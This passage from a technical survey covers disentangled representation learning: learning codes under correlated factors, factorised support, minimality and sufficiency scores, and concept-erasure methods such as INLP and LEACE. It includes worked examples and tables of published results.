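The VAIR network has two encoders. One computes the means of the code from an observation of the object. The other computes the variances from the chosen experiment alone, so it can add enough noise to hide a coordinate when that experiment does not depend on it. In a simulation with four factors, the first experiment depended on factors 1 and 2, and the second on factors 2, 3 and 4. As the theorem predicts, one coordinate encoded factor 2 by itself. Factors 3 and 4 stayed mixed because neither experiment depended on one without the other.

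VAIR received the paths of charged objects from two simulated experiments, one after a collision, where the path depends on the mass m, and one in an electric field. Less expectedly, it learned m and q/m instead of m and the charge q. This is the correct minimal code, because an object's path in an electric field depends only on q/m. When Muñoz-Gil and colleagues added a strong magnetic field as an uncontrolled disturbance, the paths in both experiments depended on both quantities, and the two learned coordinates became mixtures of them. All their data were simulated, and a real laboratory will usually have some such disturbance, so a test there would be informative.

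### Rules for mixing codes

The last kind of information comes from outside the data. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, Jung, Lee and Hong (2025) give the network rules for how parts of different images may be combined. (This is Whie Jung, not Hee-Jun Jung, who led the work on identical transformations.) A face has exactly one nose, so a mixture of two faces should take its nose from one or the other. A table can hold any collection of cups, so a mixture of two tables may take both of its cups from the same table.

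Each image has a code of K vectors, and the rule depends on the kind of factor:

- **Attributes.** For each position in the code, take the vector from the first image or the second, never both.
- **Objects.** Take any K of the 2K vectors, whatever their positions.
- **Both.** Reserve the first few positions for attributes and apply the object rule to the others.

The rest of the method stays the same. A decoder turns the mixed code into an image, and a frozen diffusion model, trained on the same dataset, tests whether the image is realistic. The encoder then encodes that image, and the result must be closer to the mixed code than to the codes of other images. Without this requirement, the mixed image could be realistic but unrelated to its code. Only the encoder is trained on these two tests, so the decoder cannot learn to compensate for a badly mixed code. Hu and colleagues used a similar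 cycle in 2017, with a discriminator instead of the diffusion model and only the attribute rule.

The attribute rule gave a DCI score of 0.84 on 3D Shapes, where the best competitor scored 0.72, and 0.46 on MPI3D, where the best competitor scored 0.34. The researchers tested the combined rule on rendered scenes in four artistic styles. After they swapped the style vector, 96.5% of the images had the intended style. The figure for the best competing method was 12.2%, even though they searched its latent code for the pair of vectors that transferred style best.

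In a separate comparison on 3D Shapes, using the object rule instead of the attribute rule lowered the DCI score from 0.89 to 0.13. A user therefore needs to know beforehand whether the factors behave like attributes or like objects.

The evidence for this method is experimental, and the attribute rule alone cannot guarantee recovery. On the square board, the warped code passes both tests because any first coordinate combined with any second gives a valid position of the ball, and the encoder can read the same pair back from the image. Jung and colleagues train on single images, so the impossibility theorem still applies, and their good scores must come partly from what their networks learn easily. Their benchmarks also have known factors and mostly rendered images, so it is unclear how well the rules work on ordinary photographs.

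## When the factors are correlated in the data

Most of the benchmarks above contain every combination of factor values equally often, but real datasets rarely do. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) give the example of foot length and body height. We can easily imagine one changing without the other, but they tend to rise together in any sample of people. We may still want a code to represent them separately, but the parts that represent them cannot be independent.

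### Two factors that agree 90% of the time

Suppose that half the balls in a dataset are large and half are small, and that 90% of the large ones are red and 90% of the small ones are blue. Large red and small blue balls then make up 45% of the images each, and large blue and small red balls 5% each. Knowing the size reduces the uncertainty about colour from 1 bit to

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

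so each factor carries about 0.53 bits about the other. A block that states the size exactly must therefore reveal 0.53 bits about colour, even if the encoder computed it without using the colour at all.

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, prove that if two factors are dependent, independent blocks cannot both hold their factors completely. For the balls, the loss is severe. If the first block encodes size exactly, a second block that is independent of it can hold at most 0.2 bits about colour. It reaches that limit by encoding the colour of only the large blue balls, the small red balls and one in nine of the others.

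The same limit applies to DisCoVR, because Slavutsky and colleagues require its shared code to be independent of the experimental condition. If 90% of treated cells were of one type and 90% of untreated cells were of another, a shared code that met this requirement could contain at most 0.2 bits of information about cell type.

Funke and colleagues also solved a continuous case exactly. Two Gaussian factors have a correlation of 0.8, and a linear model predicts each of them from slightly noisy observations of both. The table shows how much of the factors' variance three versions of the model explain:

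| Requirement on the blocks | Correlation still 0.8 | Correlation drops to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Independent | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Independent once either factor is known | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The first model uses each observation to correct the noise in the other, which adds error when the correlation disappears. The third model meets a weaker condition, I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0, where s₁ and s₂ are the factors. The correct code for the balls also meets this condition. Among balls of one size, the size block is constant, so it shares no information with the colour block.

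To train networks this way, Funke and colleagues use an adversary that compares real codes with codes whose blocks have been shuffled among images with the same label. They tested it on celebrity photographs, selected so that most of the men smiled and most of the women did not. An ordinary classifier failed to recognise 49% of the non-smiling men, and one trained with the conditional penalty failed to recognise 25%. The method needs labels with discrete values, and someone has to decide which correlations the model should ignore.

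### What models learn from correlated images

Methods without labels have nothing to condition on, and most assume a prior with independent coordinates. Träuble and colleagues prove that, with such a prior, a separated code cannot reach the best possible likelihood when the factors are continuous and correlated.

In the ball example, a decoder with separate coordinates for size and colour, drawn independently, produces each of the four kinds of ball 25% of the time, which lowers its log-likelihood by 0.53 bits per image. A mixed code keeps the size coordinate but replaces colour with "match", which records whether the ball is of a common kind (large red or small blue) or a rare one. Since 90% of the balls of each size are of the common kind, size and match are independent, and a decoder using the mixed code can reproduce the data distribution exactly. The total correlation is zero for the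 mixed code and 0.53 bits for the separated one. The mixed code therefore fits the data better, whereas in the impossibility theorem the two codes fit equally well.

Träuble and colleagues tested how much this matters by training 2,880 models without labels, using the same six methods as the study of 12,600 models. In each dataset, they correlated one pair of factors with a spread σ around the trend line, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. Their entanglement score measures how strongly two factors are tied to a shared coordinate. To compute it, they delete the links between coordinates and factors from weakest to strongest, and the score is the threshold at which the two factors are no longer connected.

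| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Typical other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: the robot arm's two movements | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on 3D Shapes and small on the other two datasets. In the best model trained on 3D Shapes with σ = 0.2, one coordinate changed size and angle together along the trend, and another changed them against it. Weakly correlated factors mostly stayed separate. The encoder's independent noise may explain this, because it favors certain axes, and this bias can outweigh a small gain in likelihood.

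The usual scores did not reveal the problem when averaged over all factors, because they showed no clear trend with the strength of the correlation. When Träuble and colleagues computed the scores for the correlated pair alone, only DCI showed a clear trend.

The mixed coordinates still contained both factors. The same 3D Shapes model could reconstruct objects whose combination of size and angle had never occurred in training, and the codes for these objects extended the grid formed by the training codes. Such a code can mostly be repaired by realigning the two axes. Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression to predict the two factors from the two mixed coordinates, then replaced the coordinates with the predictions. With 100 labelled images, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 for σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 for σ = 0.4. With 10,000 labels, the score for σ = 0.2 was still 0.15.

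Linear regression can fail for factors without a natural order, such as colour. A small neural network with 1,000 labels lowered the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but it lowered the score for colour and viewing angle only from 0.25 to 0.20.

Training on pairs of images worked better. Träuble and colleagues used the adaptive method of Locatello and colleagues to train 360 models on pairs in which exactly one factor changed. If that factor was one of the correlated two, its new value still followed the correlation. The models often reached a perfect DCI score, however strong the correlation. The theorem behind the method doesn't cover this result, because it assumes independent factors. Few natural sources of data, though, would isolate one factor at a time so cleanly.

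### Requiring every combination to be possible

Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, and Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, independently proposed a weaker requirement than independence. The support of a distribution is the set of values that have non-zero probability. It is factorised if

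support(z₁, …, zₙ) = support(z₁) × … × support(zₙ)

which means that any value of one coordinate can occur with any values of the others, however rarely. All four kinds of ball occur, so size and colour have factorised support although they are dependent.

Wang and Jordan derive the condition from the causal definition of a factor. If factors do not affect one another, and their common causes never make any value impossible, then their support must factorise. The condition can rule out some codes that mix factors, such as (x + y, x − y) on the square board. There, x + y reaches its maximum only in one corner, where x − y must be zero, but when x + y is halfway between its extremes, x − y can take its whole range. The code therefore fails the condition, even if most of the balls lie close to a diagonal.

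Roth and colleagues turn this into a penalty on each batch of codes. For every pair of coordinates, they form all combinations of the values in the batch and find the one that lies furthest from any actual code:

penalty = Σ over pairs (i, j): max over (u, v), min over z: ‖(u, v) − (zᵢ, zⱼ)‖

Here u and v are values that coordinates i and j take somewhere in the batch, and z runs over the batch's codes. One large blue ball is enough to fill its corner, but it has to be in the batch. A batch of 64 contains no large blue ball about 4% of the time if size and colour agree in 90% of images, and 73% of the time if they agree in 99%. In those batches the penalty pushes against the correct code.

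On 3D Shapes, adding the penalty to a β-VAE had the following effect on DCI disentanglement, in percent. Roth and colleagues trained on correlated images, tested on uncorrelated ones, and tuned the settings of each method:

| Correlation in the training data | β-VAE | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 91.2 |
| One pair of factors | 71.6 | 80.9 |
| Two pairs | 55.6 | 67.6 |
| Three pairs | 37.1 | 47.9 |
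| One factor tied to all the others | 38.0 | 63.5 |

The penalty improved the score in every row, but it added 20 points even without correlation, so its benefit cannot come only from tolerating dependence. With three correlated pairs, the score was still barely half the score with none. Jung and colleagues report a smaller drop for the rules for mixing codes on data of the same kind. With three correlated pairs, DCI fell from 0.84 to 0.80, averaged over three runs.

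Factorised support alone does not determine the factors. Independent coordinates always have factorised support, so every false code in the impossibility theorem passes the test, as does the code of size and match. Wang and Jordan prove a recovery theorem for factors that range over intervals, but it needs further restrictions on how two candidate codes can be related. They added some of these restrictions after other researchers found a counterexample to an earlier version. Ahuja and colleagues use data from interventions to justify assuming factorised support. Simon and colleagues also require the factors' effects on the image to be at right angles to each other. *Mechanistic Independence* likewise defines factors by how they act on the observations, so a change in the factors' distribution does not matter.

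### Minimal and sufficient blocks

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, keep the language of information but change what they ask of it. Suppose that block zⱼ is meant to hold factor yᵢ of an image x. They set four conditions:

1. Once yᵢ is known, zⱼ carries no information about the other factors.
2. Once yᵢ is known, zⱼ carries no information about nuisances, such as the background.
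3. Once zⱼ is known, the other blocks add no information about yᵢ.
4. The whole code contains all the information about yᵢ that the image does.

The code (size, colour) meets all four conditions for the balls. Among large balls the size block is constant, so it provides no further information about colour or background. The size block already gives the size, so the colour block adds nothing about it. Together the two blocks give both factors exactly. Under these conditions, the 0.53 bits that the blocks share no longer count as a fault.

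The code (size, match) fails. Among red balls, match completely determines size, so a block that is supposed to hold only colour carries 0.47 bits about size. Match alone gives no information about colour, so the size block adds a full bit about it.

Almudévar and Ortega score a code by its minimality and sufficiency. Minimality is the share of a block's information about x that concerns its factor, I(zⱼ; yᵢ) / I(zⱼ; x). Sufficiency is the share of the factor's information that the block holds, I(zⱼ; yᵢ) / I(yᵢ; x). Minimality is averaged over blocks, using the highest-scoring factor for each, and sufficiency is averaged over factors, using the highest-scoring block for each. Perfect sufficiency is equivalent to conditions 3 and 4. Perfect minimality implies conditions 1 and 2 but is stricter, because a block that meets both conditions could still encode a combination of another factor and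 a nuisance that reveals neither alone.

For the balls, the scores are:

| Code | Total correlation (bits) | MIG | Minimality | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (size, colour) | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| (size, match) | 0 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| (size, size and colour together) | 1 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 1 |

The second code scores better than the correct one on both total correlation and MIG. Other measures also become unreliable. Joshi and colleagues found that when factors were strongly correlated, MCC rose as high as 0.97 for a code that mixed them, while DCI disentanglement penalized correct codes.

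Almudévar and Ortega tested their scores on hand-built codes for four factors with adjustable dependence. Of the measures they compared, only minimality and sufficiency stayed at 1 for a perfect code at every level of dependence. They then trained 36 encoders on each of three image datasets. As the factors became more dependent, sufficiency still predicted how accurately a classifier could read each factor from a single coordinate, but the other measures became worse predictors. This is not very surprising, because sufficiency measures the information about a factor in its best coordinate. Computing the scores requires sorting values into bins, which becomes impractical for blocks of many numbers.

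A more serious weakness appears when the correlation is very strong. If size and colour agree in 99% of images, a code that encodes size twice and ignores colour scores 1 for minimality and 0.96 for sufficiency. But colour predictions from this code will be wrong whenever the two disagree, as with a large blue ball. Funke and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy on data without the correlation, where this code would predict colour no better than chance.

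### Combinations that never occur

If the data contain no large blue balls at all, three kinds of ball remain, and the support of size and colour is no longer factorised. A code that tells the three kinds apart and has factorised support must distinguish them all with a single coordinate, because three is not a product of two smaller whole numbers. Taken strictly, the support condition therefore requires a code that mixes size and colour.

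The same happens when one factor determines another. A shadow's position follows from the positions of the lamp and the object, so most combinations of the three are impossible. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit in which voltage equals current times resistance. A code that leaves out the voltage loses no information, but none of the measures they tested can distinguish this from the loss of an independent factor. Almudévar and Ortega's conditions allow a separate block for the shadow or the voltage because they don't require blocks to vary freely. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) extends the conditional approach to unlabelled subtypes within each attribute, but still requires that no attribute affects another.

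If size and colour are perfectly correlated, no condition on the data can separate them. A code that represents size twice meets all four conditions, and pairs of images don't help because neither factor changes alone. When a spurious feature always accompanies one that causes the label, Wang and Jordan's method for labelled data excludes both.

A model may still handle a missing combination correctly, as the 3D Shapes model did with unseen sizes and angles. Researchers study this as a separate problem for classifiers. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) considers training data with waterbirds on water and landbirds on both land and water. The goal is a classifier that also recognises waterbirds on land, a combination missing from the training data even though both bird types and both backgrounds appear in it.

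According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), models that combine the factors correctly and models that do not can have the same training loss, and the chance of getting a correct model falls sharply as the number of missing combinations grows. Networks tend to map an unseen combination to an output from the training data, so a large blue ball might come out as large and red. Träuble and colleagues examined only a few models in this way, chosen for their high DCI scores, so those models' success may not be typical. The dependable remedy is to collect or render examples of the missing combinations, such as large blue balls.

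## Separating information compared with removing it

A code that separates identity from pose still contains identity, and some users want it removed. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, called the controlled removal of information "tightly related" to disentanglement, citing Bengio and colleagues and Mathieu and colleagues. Research on removal has mostly developed around text, under the name concept erasure. A typical aim is to stop a program that screens job applications from using the applicant's gender.

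If a code is perfectly separated, deleting the block that encodes gender removes gender and nothing else. But most erasure methods start from the mixed code of an ordinary network and don't separate it.

### Removal with an adversary

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested the reversed gradient of domain-adversarial training on tweets. They trained an encoder to predict either a tweet's sentiment, as shown by its emojis, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They trained an adversary to predict the author's race, gender or age from the code. The race labels were estimates based on the author's location and words. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right half the time.

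The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% in every setting, which looked like success. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on codes of the same tweets. It beat the adversary every time:

| Encoder's task | Attribute | New classifier, no adversary in training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
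| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the 56.0% rose to 59.7%. The attribute probably leaks because the encoder is trained only against the current adversary at each step, and the adversary never trains on a fixed code. Larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed the attribute completely. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, notes that Barrett and colleagues (2019) later challenged these conclusions.

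### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues wanted a method that works on finished codes and needs no adversary. They call a set of codes guarded against a class of classifiers if no classifier in the class can predict the attribute better than by always guessing its most common value. The codes are linearly guarded if this holds for all linear classifiers. Their method, iterative nullspace projection or INLP, aims at linear guarding:

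1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute. Let w be its weight vector, scaled to length 1.
2. Replace each code x by x − (w·x)w. This projects x onto the nullspace of w, the set of vectors that w maps to zero, so the classifier becomes useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected codes, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing.

One round of removal is rarely enough, because many directions in a large code each carry part of the information. For a binary attribute, each round removes one dimension from the code.

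Ravfogel and colleagues tried removing gender information from GloVe vectors, which represent words as numbers learned from the words that appear near them. They labelled 7,500 words as male-biased and 7,500 as female-biased, according to their position along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". A linear classifier told the groups apart with 100% accuracy, as expected, since the labels came from a direction in the same vectors. After 35 rounds of removal, linear accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

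A different non-linear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, did no better than chance on the same projected vectors. If Ravfogel and colleagues had used only that probe, they might have concluded that the vectors no longer contained gender information.

The experiment also showed that gender information was spread widely through the word embeddings. Ten rounds of INLP lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man", lowered it only to 80.7%. Even after INLP, words were still largely grouped by their original gender bias. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the share of originally biased words among its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

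### Least-squares erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated training with a formula. They proved that three statements about a code are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of the attribute achieves a lower loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss.
- The average code is the same for every value of the attribute.
- Every coordinate has zero covariance with the attribute.

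The proof uses the convexity of the loss. A linear predictor's average output for a group depends only on the group's average code, and replacing each member's output with that average cannot increase a convex loss. If all groups have the same average code, this replacement gives everyone the same output, so the linear predictor can do no better than a constant one.

It is therefore enough to make the averages equal, and LEACE does this with the smallest possible change to the codes in mean squared distance. For a binary attribute, let μ be the average code, Σ the covariance matrix of the code (assumed invertible) and c the vector of covariances between its coordinates and the attribute. The erased code is

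r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

The fraction is proportional to the best linear prediction of the attribute. LEACE subtracts the fraction times c, the direction in which the group averages differ.

LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase information about 18 part-of-speech tags from the 768-dimensional representations of BERT, a language model. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than chance. On short biographies encoded by BERT, LEACE reduced linear prediction of gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

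Fairness improved less reliably. The typical gap between men and women in how often the profession classifier correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, but rose to 0.158 when Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the erased codes. Preventing linear classifiers from predicting gender across all biographies does not rule out gender differences within one profession.

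### One small code, four outcomes

Let a be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let b be an independent standard Gaussian, and let the code be

x = (a + b, b)

Suppose a is the attribute to remove.

**INLP.** The first number minus the second equals a, so a linear classifier with weights in the direction (1, −1) always predicts a correctly. INLP removes that direction, which leaves both coordinates equal to (a + 2b)/2. This value still correlates with a (1/√5, or about 0.45), so INLP needs another round. That round removes the only remaining direction, and all the information about b is lost with it.

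**LEACE.** The covariance of x with a is c = (1, 0), and

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], so Σ⁻¹c = (1, −1)

The fraction in the formula equals a, so LEACE subtracts a from the first coordinate and returns (b, b). LEACE and INLP use the same weights to measure a, but LEACE moves the points along (1, 0), the direction that separates the two averages, while INLP moves them along the direction of the weights.

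**Disentangling.** A disentangled code is (a, b). It contains everything that x does, and deleting its first coordinate leaves b.

| Result | Information about a | Information about b |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round: a + 2b | Some | Most |
| INLP, two rounds: nothing | None | None |
| LEACE: (b, b) | None | All |
| Disentangled: (a, b) | All, in one place | All, in one place |

The example makes LEACE look more effective than it generally is, because a only shifts the average of x. Suppose x also had a third coordinate that was 0 when a = −1, and +1 or −1 with equal probability when a = +1. LEACE would not change this coordinate, because its average is 0 for both values of a and it is uncorrelated with everything else. But a could still be recovered exactly from the coordinate's absolute value, which is 0 when a = −1 and 1 when a = +1.

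The third coordinate also shows how two definitions of "linear guarding" differ. A linear rule that predicts a = +1 whenever this coordinate exceeds 0.5 is right 75% of the time, so the code is not guarded under Ravfogel and colleagues' definition. It is guarded under Belrose and colleagues' definition, because a linear classifier trained with an ordinary convex loss would learn to output a constant.

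### Goals, labels and guarantees

| | Separation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| What should remain | Every factor, each in its own block | Everything except the attribute |
| Labels | None, pairs, or labels for some factors | Values of the attribute, at least for fitting |
| Undoing the change | Put the block back | Impossible from the erased code alone |
| Theorems | The data determine the factors, under assumptions | Stated predictors fail, under assumptions |
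| Typical failure | A block leaks, or mixes several factors | A stronger probe succeeds, or useful information disappears |

Removal is meant to be irreversible. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, criticise earlier non-linear methods for learning invertible functions, which training makes only nearly non-invertible. An invertible function loses no information, so it can make an attribute harder to read but cannot delete it. The same property makes an invertible encoder ideal for separation.

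LEACE's guarantee is exact only for the dataset used to compute the averages. Releasing that dataset can be risky, as Johansson found for INLP and for a simpler method that projects out the difference between the two class averages. This projection makes the averages equal. Suppose one class contains the values 1 and 3, and the other class also averages 2. If the 1 is held out, the rest of its class averages 3, so the 1 is closer to the other class's average. Johansson proved that a nearest-average classifier tested on items held out this way never gets one right, except by a tie.

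A classifier that is always wrong provides as much information about the labels as one that is always right. After applying a projection to remove label information from the codes, Johansson recovered the labels by grouping items that were as *unlike* each other as possible. This often produced no errors when the codes had many more dimensions than there were items. It worked even for random labels unrelated to the original codes, because the projection itself had encoded them in the data. Fitting the projection on separate data avoids the problem.

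### Deleting a block

Creager's group tried to get removal from separation. Earlier fair encoders, among them the variational fair autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues, had to know during training which attribute to remove. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, wanted to postpone that choice. Their model, FFVAE, gives each sensitive attribute aⱼ its own coordinate sⱼ and puts everything else in z. Training maximises

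E[log p(x|z,s) + α log p(a|s)] − γ KL(q(z,s) ‖ q(z) ∏ q(sⱼ)) − KL(q(z,s|x) ‖ p(z,s))

The α term makes each sⱼ predict its attribute. The γ term penalises dependence between z and the sensitive coordinates, but not within z. It is a total correlation, which an adversary estimates from shuffled codes as in FactorVAE. The user can delete the age and gender coordinates, or replace them with noise, to make a later classifier ignore those attributes. FFVAE needs the sensitive labels for training but not to encode new people, which helps where the law restricts collecting those labels.

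FFVAE balanced fairness and accuracy as well as or better than earlier disentangling methods for most of the subgroups tested, on both community crime data and celebrity photographs. The measure of fairness was demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of the sensitive attribute.

Deleting a coordinate removes its attribute only if two conditions hold. First, the coordinate sⱼ must determine the attribute aⱼ, because the loss makes z independent of sⱼ, not aⱼ. If sⱼ is wrong for some women, z can mark those women, along with enough correctly classified women to stay independent of sⱼ. Everyone with the mark is then a woman, so z still contains information about the attribute after sⱼ is deleted. Second, the attributes must be roughly independent of one another. Two attributes that agree in 90% of cases, like the size and colour of the balls in the previous section,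 cannot both have complete and independent coordinates.

Separation can make predictions fairer even if no information is removed. Locatello and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* that predictions from ordinary codes can be substantially unfair even when the sensitive variable and the target are independent. For instance, in the small example above, the best linear estimate of b from a + b alone is half that sum. The estimate averages 0.5 for people with a = +1 and −0.5 for people with a = −1, although b is distributed identically in both groups.

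Across many codes and datasets, higher disentanglement scores correlated with fairer predictions, and the correlation appeared to persist after accounting for accuracy. This suggests that partial separation has some benefit, but it doesn't show that information about group membership was removed, because a classifier can treat two groups alike while the code still identifies them.

Deleting one block of a latent code does not remove information that other blocks also hold. Jha and colleagues could recover the class from the unspecified codes of several models, so anyone who plans to delete a block should first probe the remaining blocks for the information they want to remove.

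### What the removed part contains

In the small example, the part that a projection removes is a clean code of the attribute, as it would be if removing information were the same as separating it. INLP's first direction is exactly a, and so is the amount that LEACE subtracts.

A little noise spoils this. Let the code be (a + b, b + e), where e is another independent standard Gaussian. LEACE now subtracts

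a + (b − e)/2

from the first coordinate. Only two-thirds of the variance of this quantity comes from a. The removed part is the best *linear estimate* of the attribute, rescaled, and an estimate contains whatever it failed to cancel.

INLP has more difficulty preserving other information because it repeats the removal step many times. For the biographies encoded by BERT, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers in succession, and accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. They also examined a version in which each coordinate represented a word. The words whose weights changed most were the gendered words "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her", but others high on the list seemed unrelated to gender.

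Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, tested the removed directions more directly, using language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In their dataset, the answer depends on two features: how a phrase is related in meaning to the phrase that replaces it, and whether the surrounding sentence preserves or reverses that relation. For example, "I saw a dog" implies "I saw an animal", but "I saw no dog" does not imply "I saw no animal".

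Rozanova and colleagues used INLP to erase the two features separately and together. For one model with an accuracy of 79.8%, none of these erasures changed the accuracy by more than 0.4 percentage points. Even erasing the correct answer lowered that model's accuracy by only 1.6 points, though it lowered another model's by 16.5. Linear probes could no longer find the features, yet the models evidently still had the information they needed. Rozanova and colleagues attribute this to INLP removing only a few directions from a very large code.

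They then did the reverse, keeping only the directions that INLP had found. The results were closer to those expected from the known structure of the task. The directions therefore seem to hold useful information about the attribute, but not all of it, and the biographies suggest that they hold other information too. Ravfogel and colleagues themselves mention disentanglement only as a possible future use of INLP.

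### An attribute that goes with the task

Removing an attribute also removes useful information when the attribute is correlated with something the user wants to keep. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with these tubes, so a tube reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

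Suppose a linear score is higher by d, on average, for images with a collapsed lung, and reveals nothing about the tube beyond the diagnosis. Its average must then differ between images with and without a tube by

(0.88 − 0.11) d = 0.77 d

LEACE forces this difference to zero over the whole dataset. Then either d is zero and the score is useless, or the score must vary with the tube among patients who share a diagnosis. A linear eraser therefore cannot remove linear information about the attribute both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal for the task.

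TC-LEACE, a variant proposed by He and colleagues, equalises the averages within each diagnosis and allows the association that the diagnosis itself implies. Ravfogel and colleagues had made a similar change to INLP, training each classifier on people from a single profession. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

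| Prediction | Original code | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, within a diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made the linear model's diagnosis much worse but hid the tube no better than TC-LEACE did. The neural network's diagnosis suffered little with either method, because a guarantee that covers only linear models does little to limit non-linear ones, whether they are diagnosing the patient or detecting the tube.

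The usual checks would have missed the leak in the LEACE codes, which showed up only in the comparison within each diagnosis. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, as the theorem requires. An attacker who saw only the erased codes reached 0.804, less than the 0.886 that anyone could reach from the diagnosis alone.

The conflict weakens when the task and attribute are nearly independent. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, most of them weakly associated. TC-LEACE helped for the strongly associated pairs, but its advantage across all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The linear guarantee did not extend to nonlinear attackers: after LEACE, a linear attacker scored between 0.54 and 0.55 on new images, while a small neural network scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

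### The most that perfect erasure can keep

Fully removing an attribute A from a code X means producing an erased code Z that has zero mutual information with A. According to *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), Z can then hold at most H(X|A) bits of information about X, which is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known.

A choice among four equally likely words (king, queen, actor and actress) has 2 bits of entropy. Gender accounts for 1 of them, so perfect erasure of gender can keep 1 bit. Mapping king and queen to "monarch", and actor and actress to "performer", keeps that bit.

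But a map that gives king and actress one symbol and queen and actor another also removes gender, because each symbol is equally likely for both genders. Z still has 1 bit of information about the word, but none about the occupation. The two maps have the same mutual information with X, so maximizing it favors neither. The erasure functions in the paper include arbitrary pairings of this kind. The same freedom allowed the mirrored angles in the example with two cars.

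The paper also states that the limit is out of reach when the groups have differently shaped distributions, which seems too strong. Let king and actor stay equally likely among the male words, but let queen make up 90% of the female words and actress 10%. Use three symbols and allow random choices:

| Word | Symbol 1 | Symbol 2 | Symbol 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Actor | 0 | 80% | 20% |
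| Queen | 55.6% | 44.4% | 0 |
| Actress | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The three symbols have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% for both genders, so the symbol Z carries no information about gender. The symbol and the gender together determine the word, so Z reaches the limit of H(X|A), here about 0.73 bits. A classifier may still be unable to make good use of a symbol that means "actor or queen".

In simulations with known distributions, INLP and LEACE kept most of the useful information but did not fully remove the attribute. Two non-linear methods, FaRM and KRaM, removed it but also lost much of the useful information. The paper's own method reached the limit when the groups had matching distributions. With real word vectors, it has to estimate those distributions from a finite sample.

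### Non-linear erasure in 2025 and 2026

Belrose and colleagues conjectured that protecting an attribute from every non-linear predictor without destroying other information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, a code could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to find it. In 2025, Saillenfest and Lemberger still described non-linear erasure as "largely an open problem".

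Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that the best earlier method still left a non-linear classifier 12 to 14 percentage points above chance on BERT codes fine-tuned for a task. Their method, Obliviator, changes the code in many small steps to reduce a measure of dependence called HSIC, which compares two variables through flexible non-linear functions. With suitable functions, HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent. After this process, the classifiers they tried scored close to chance.

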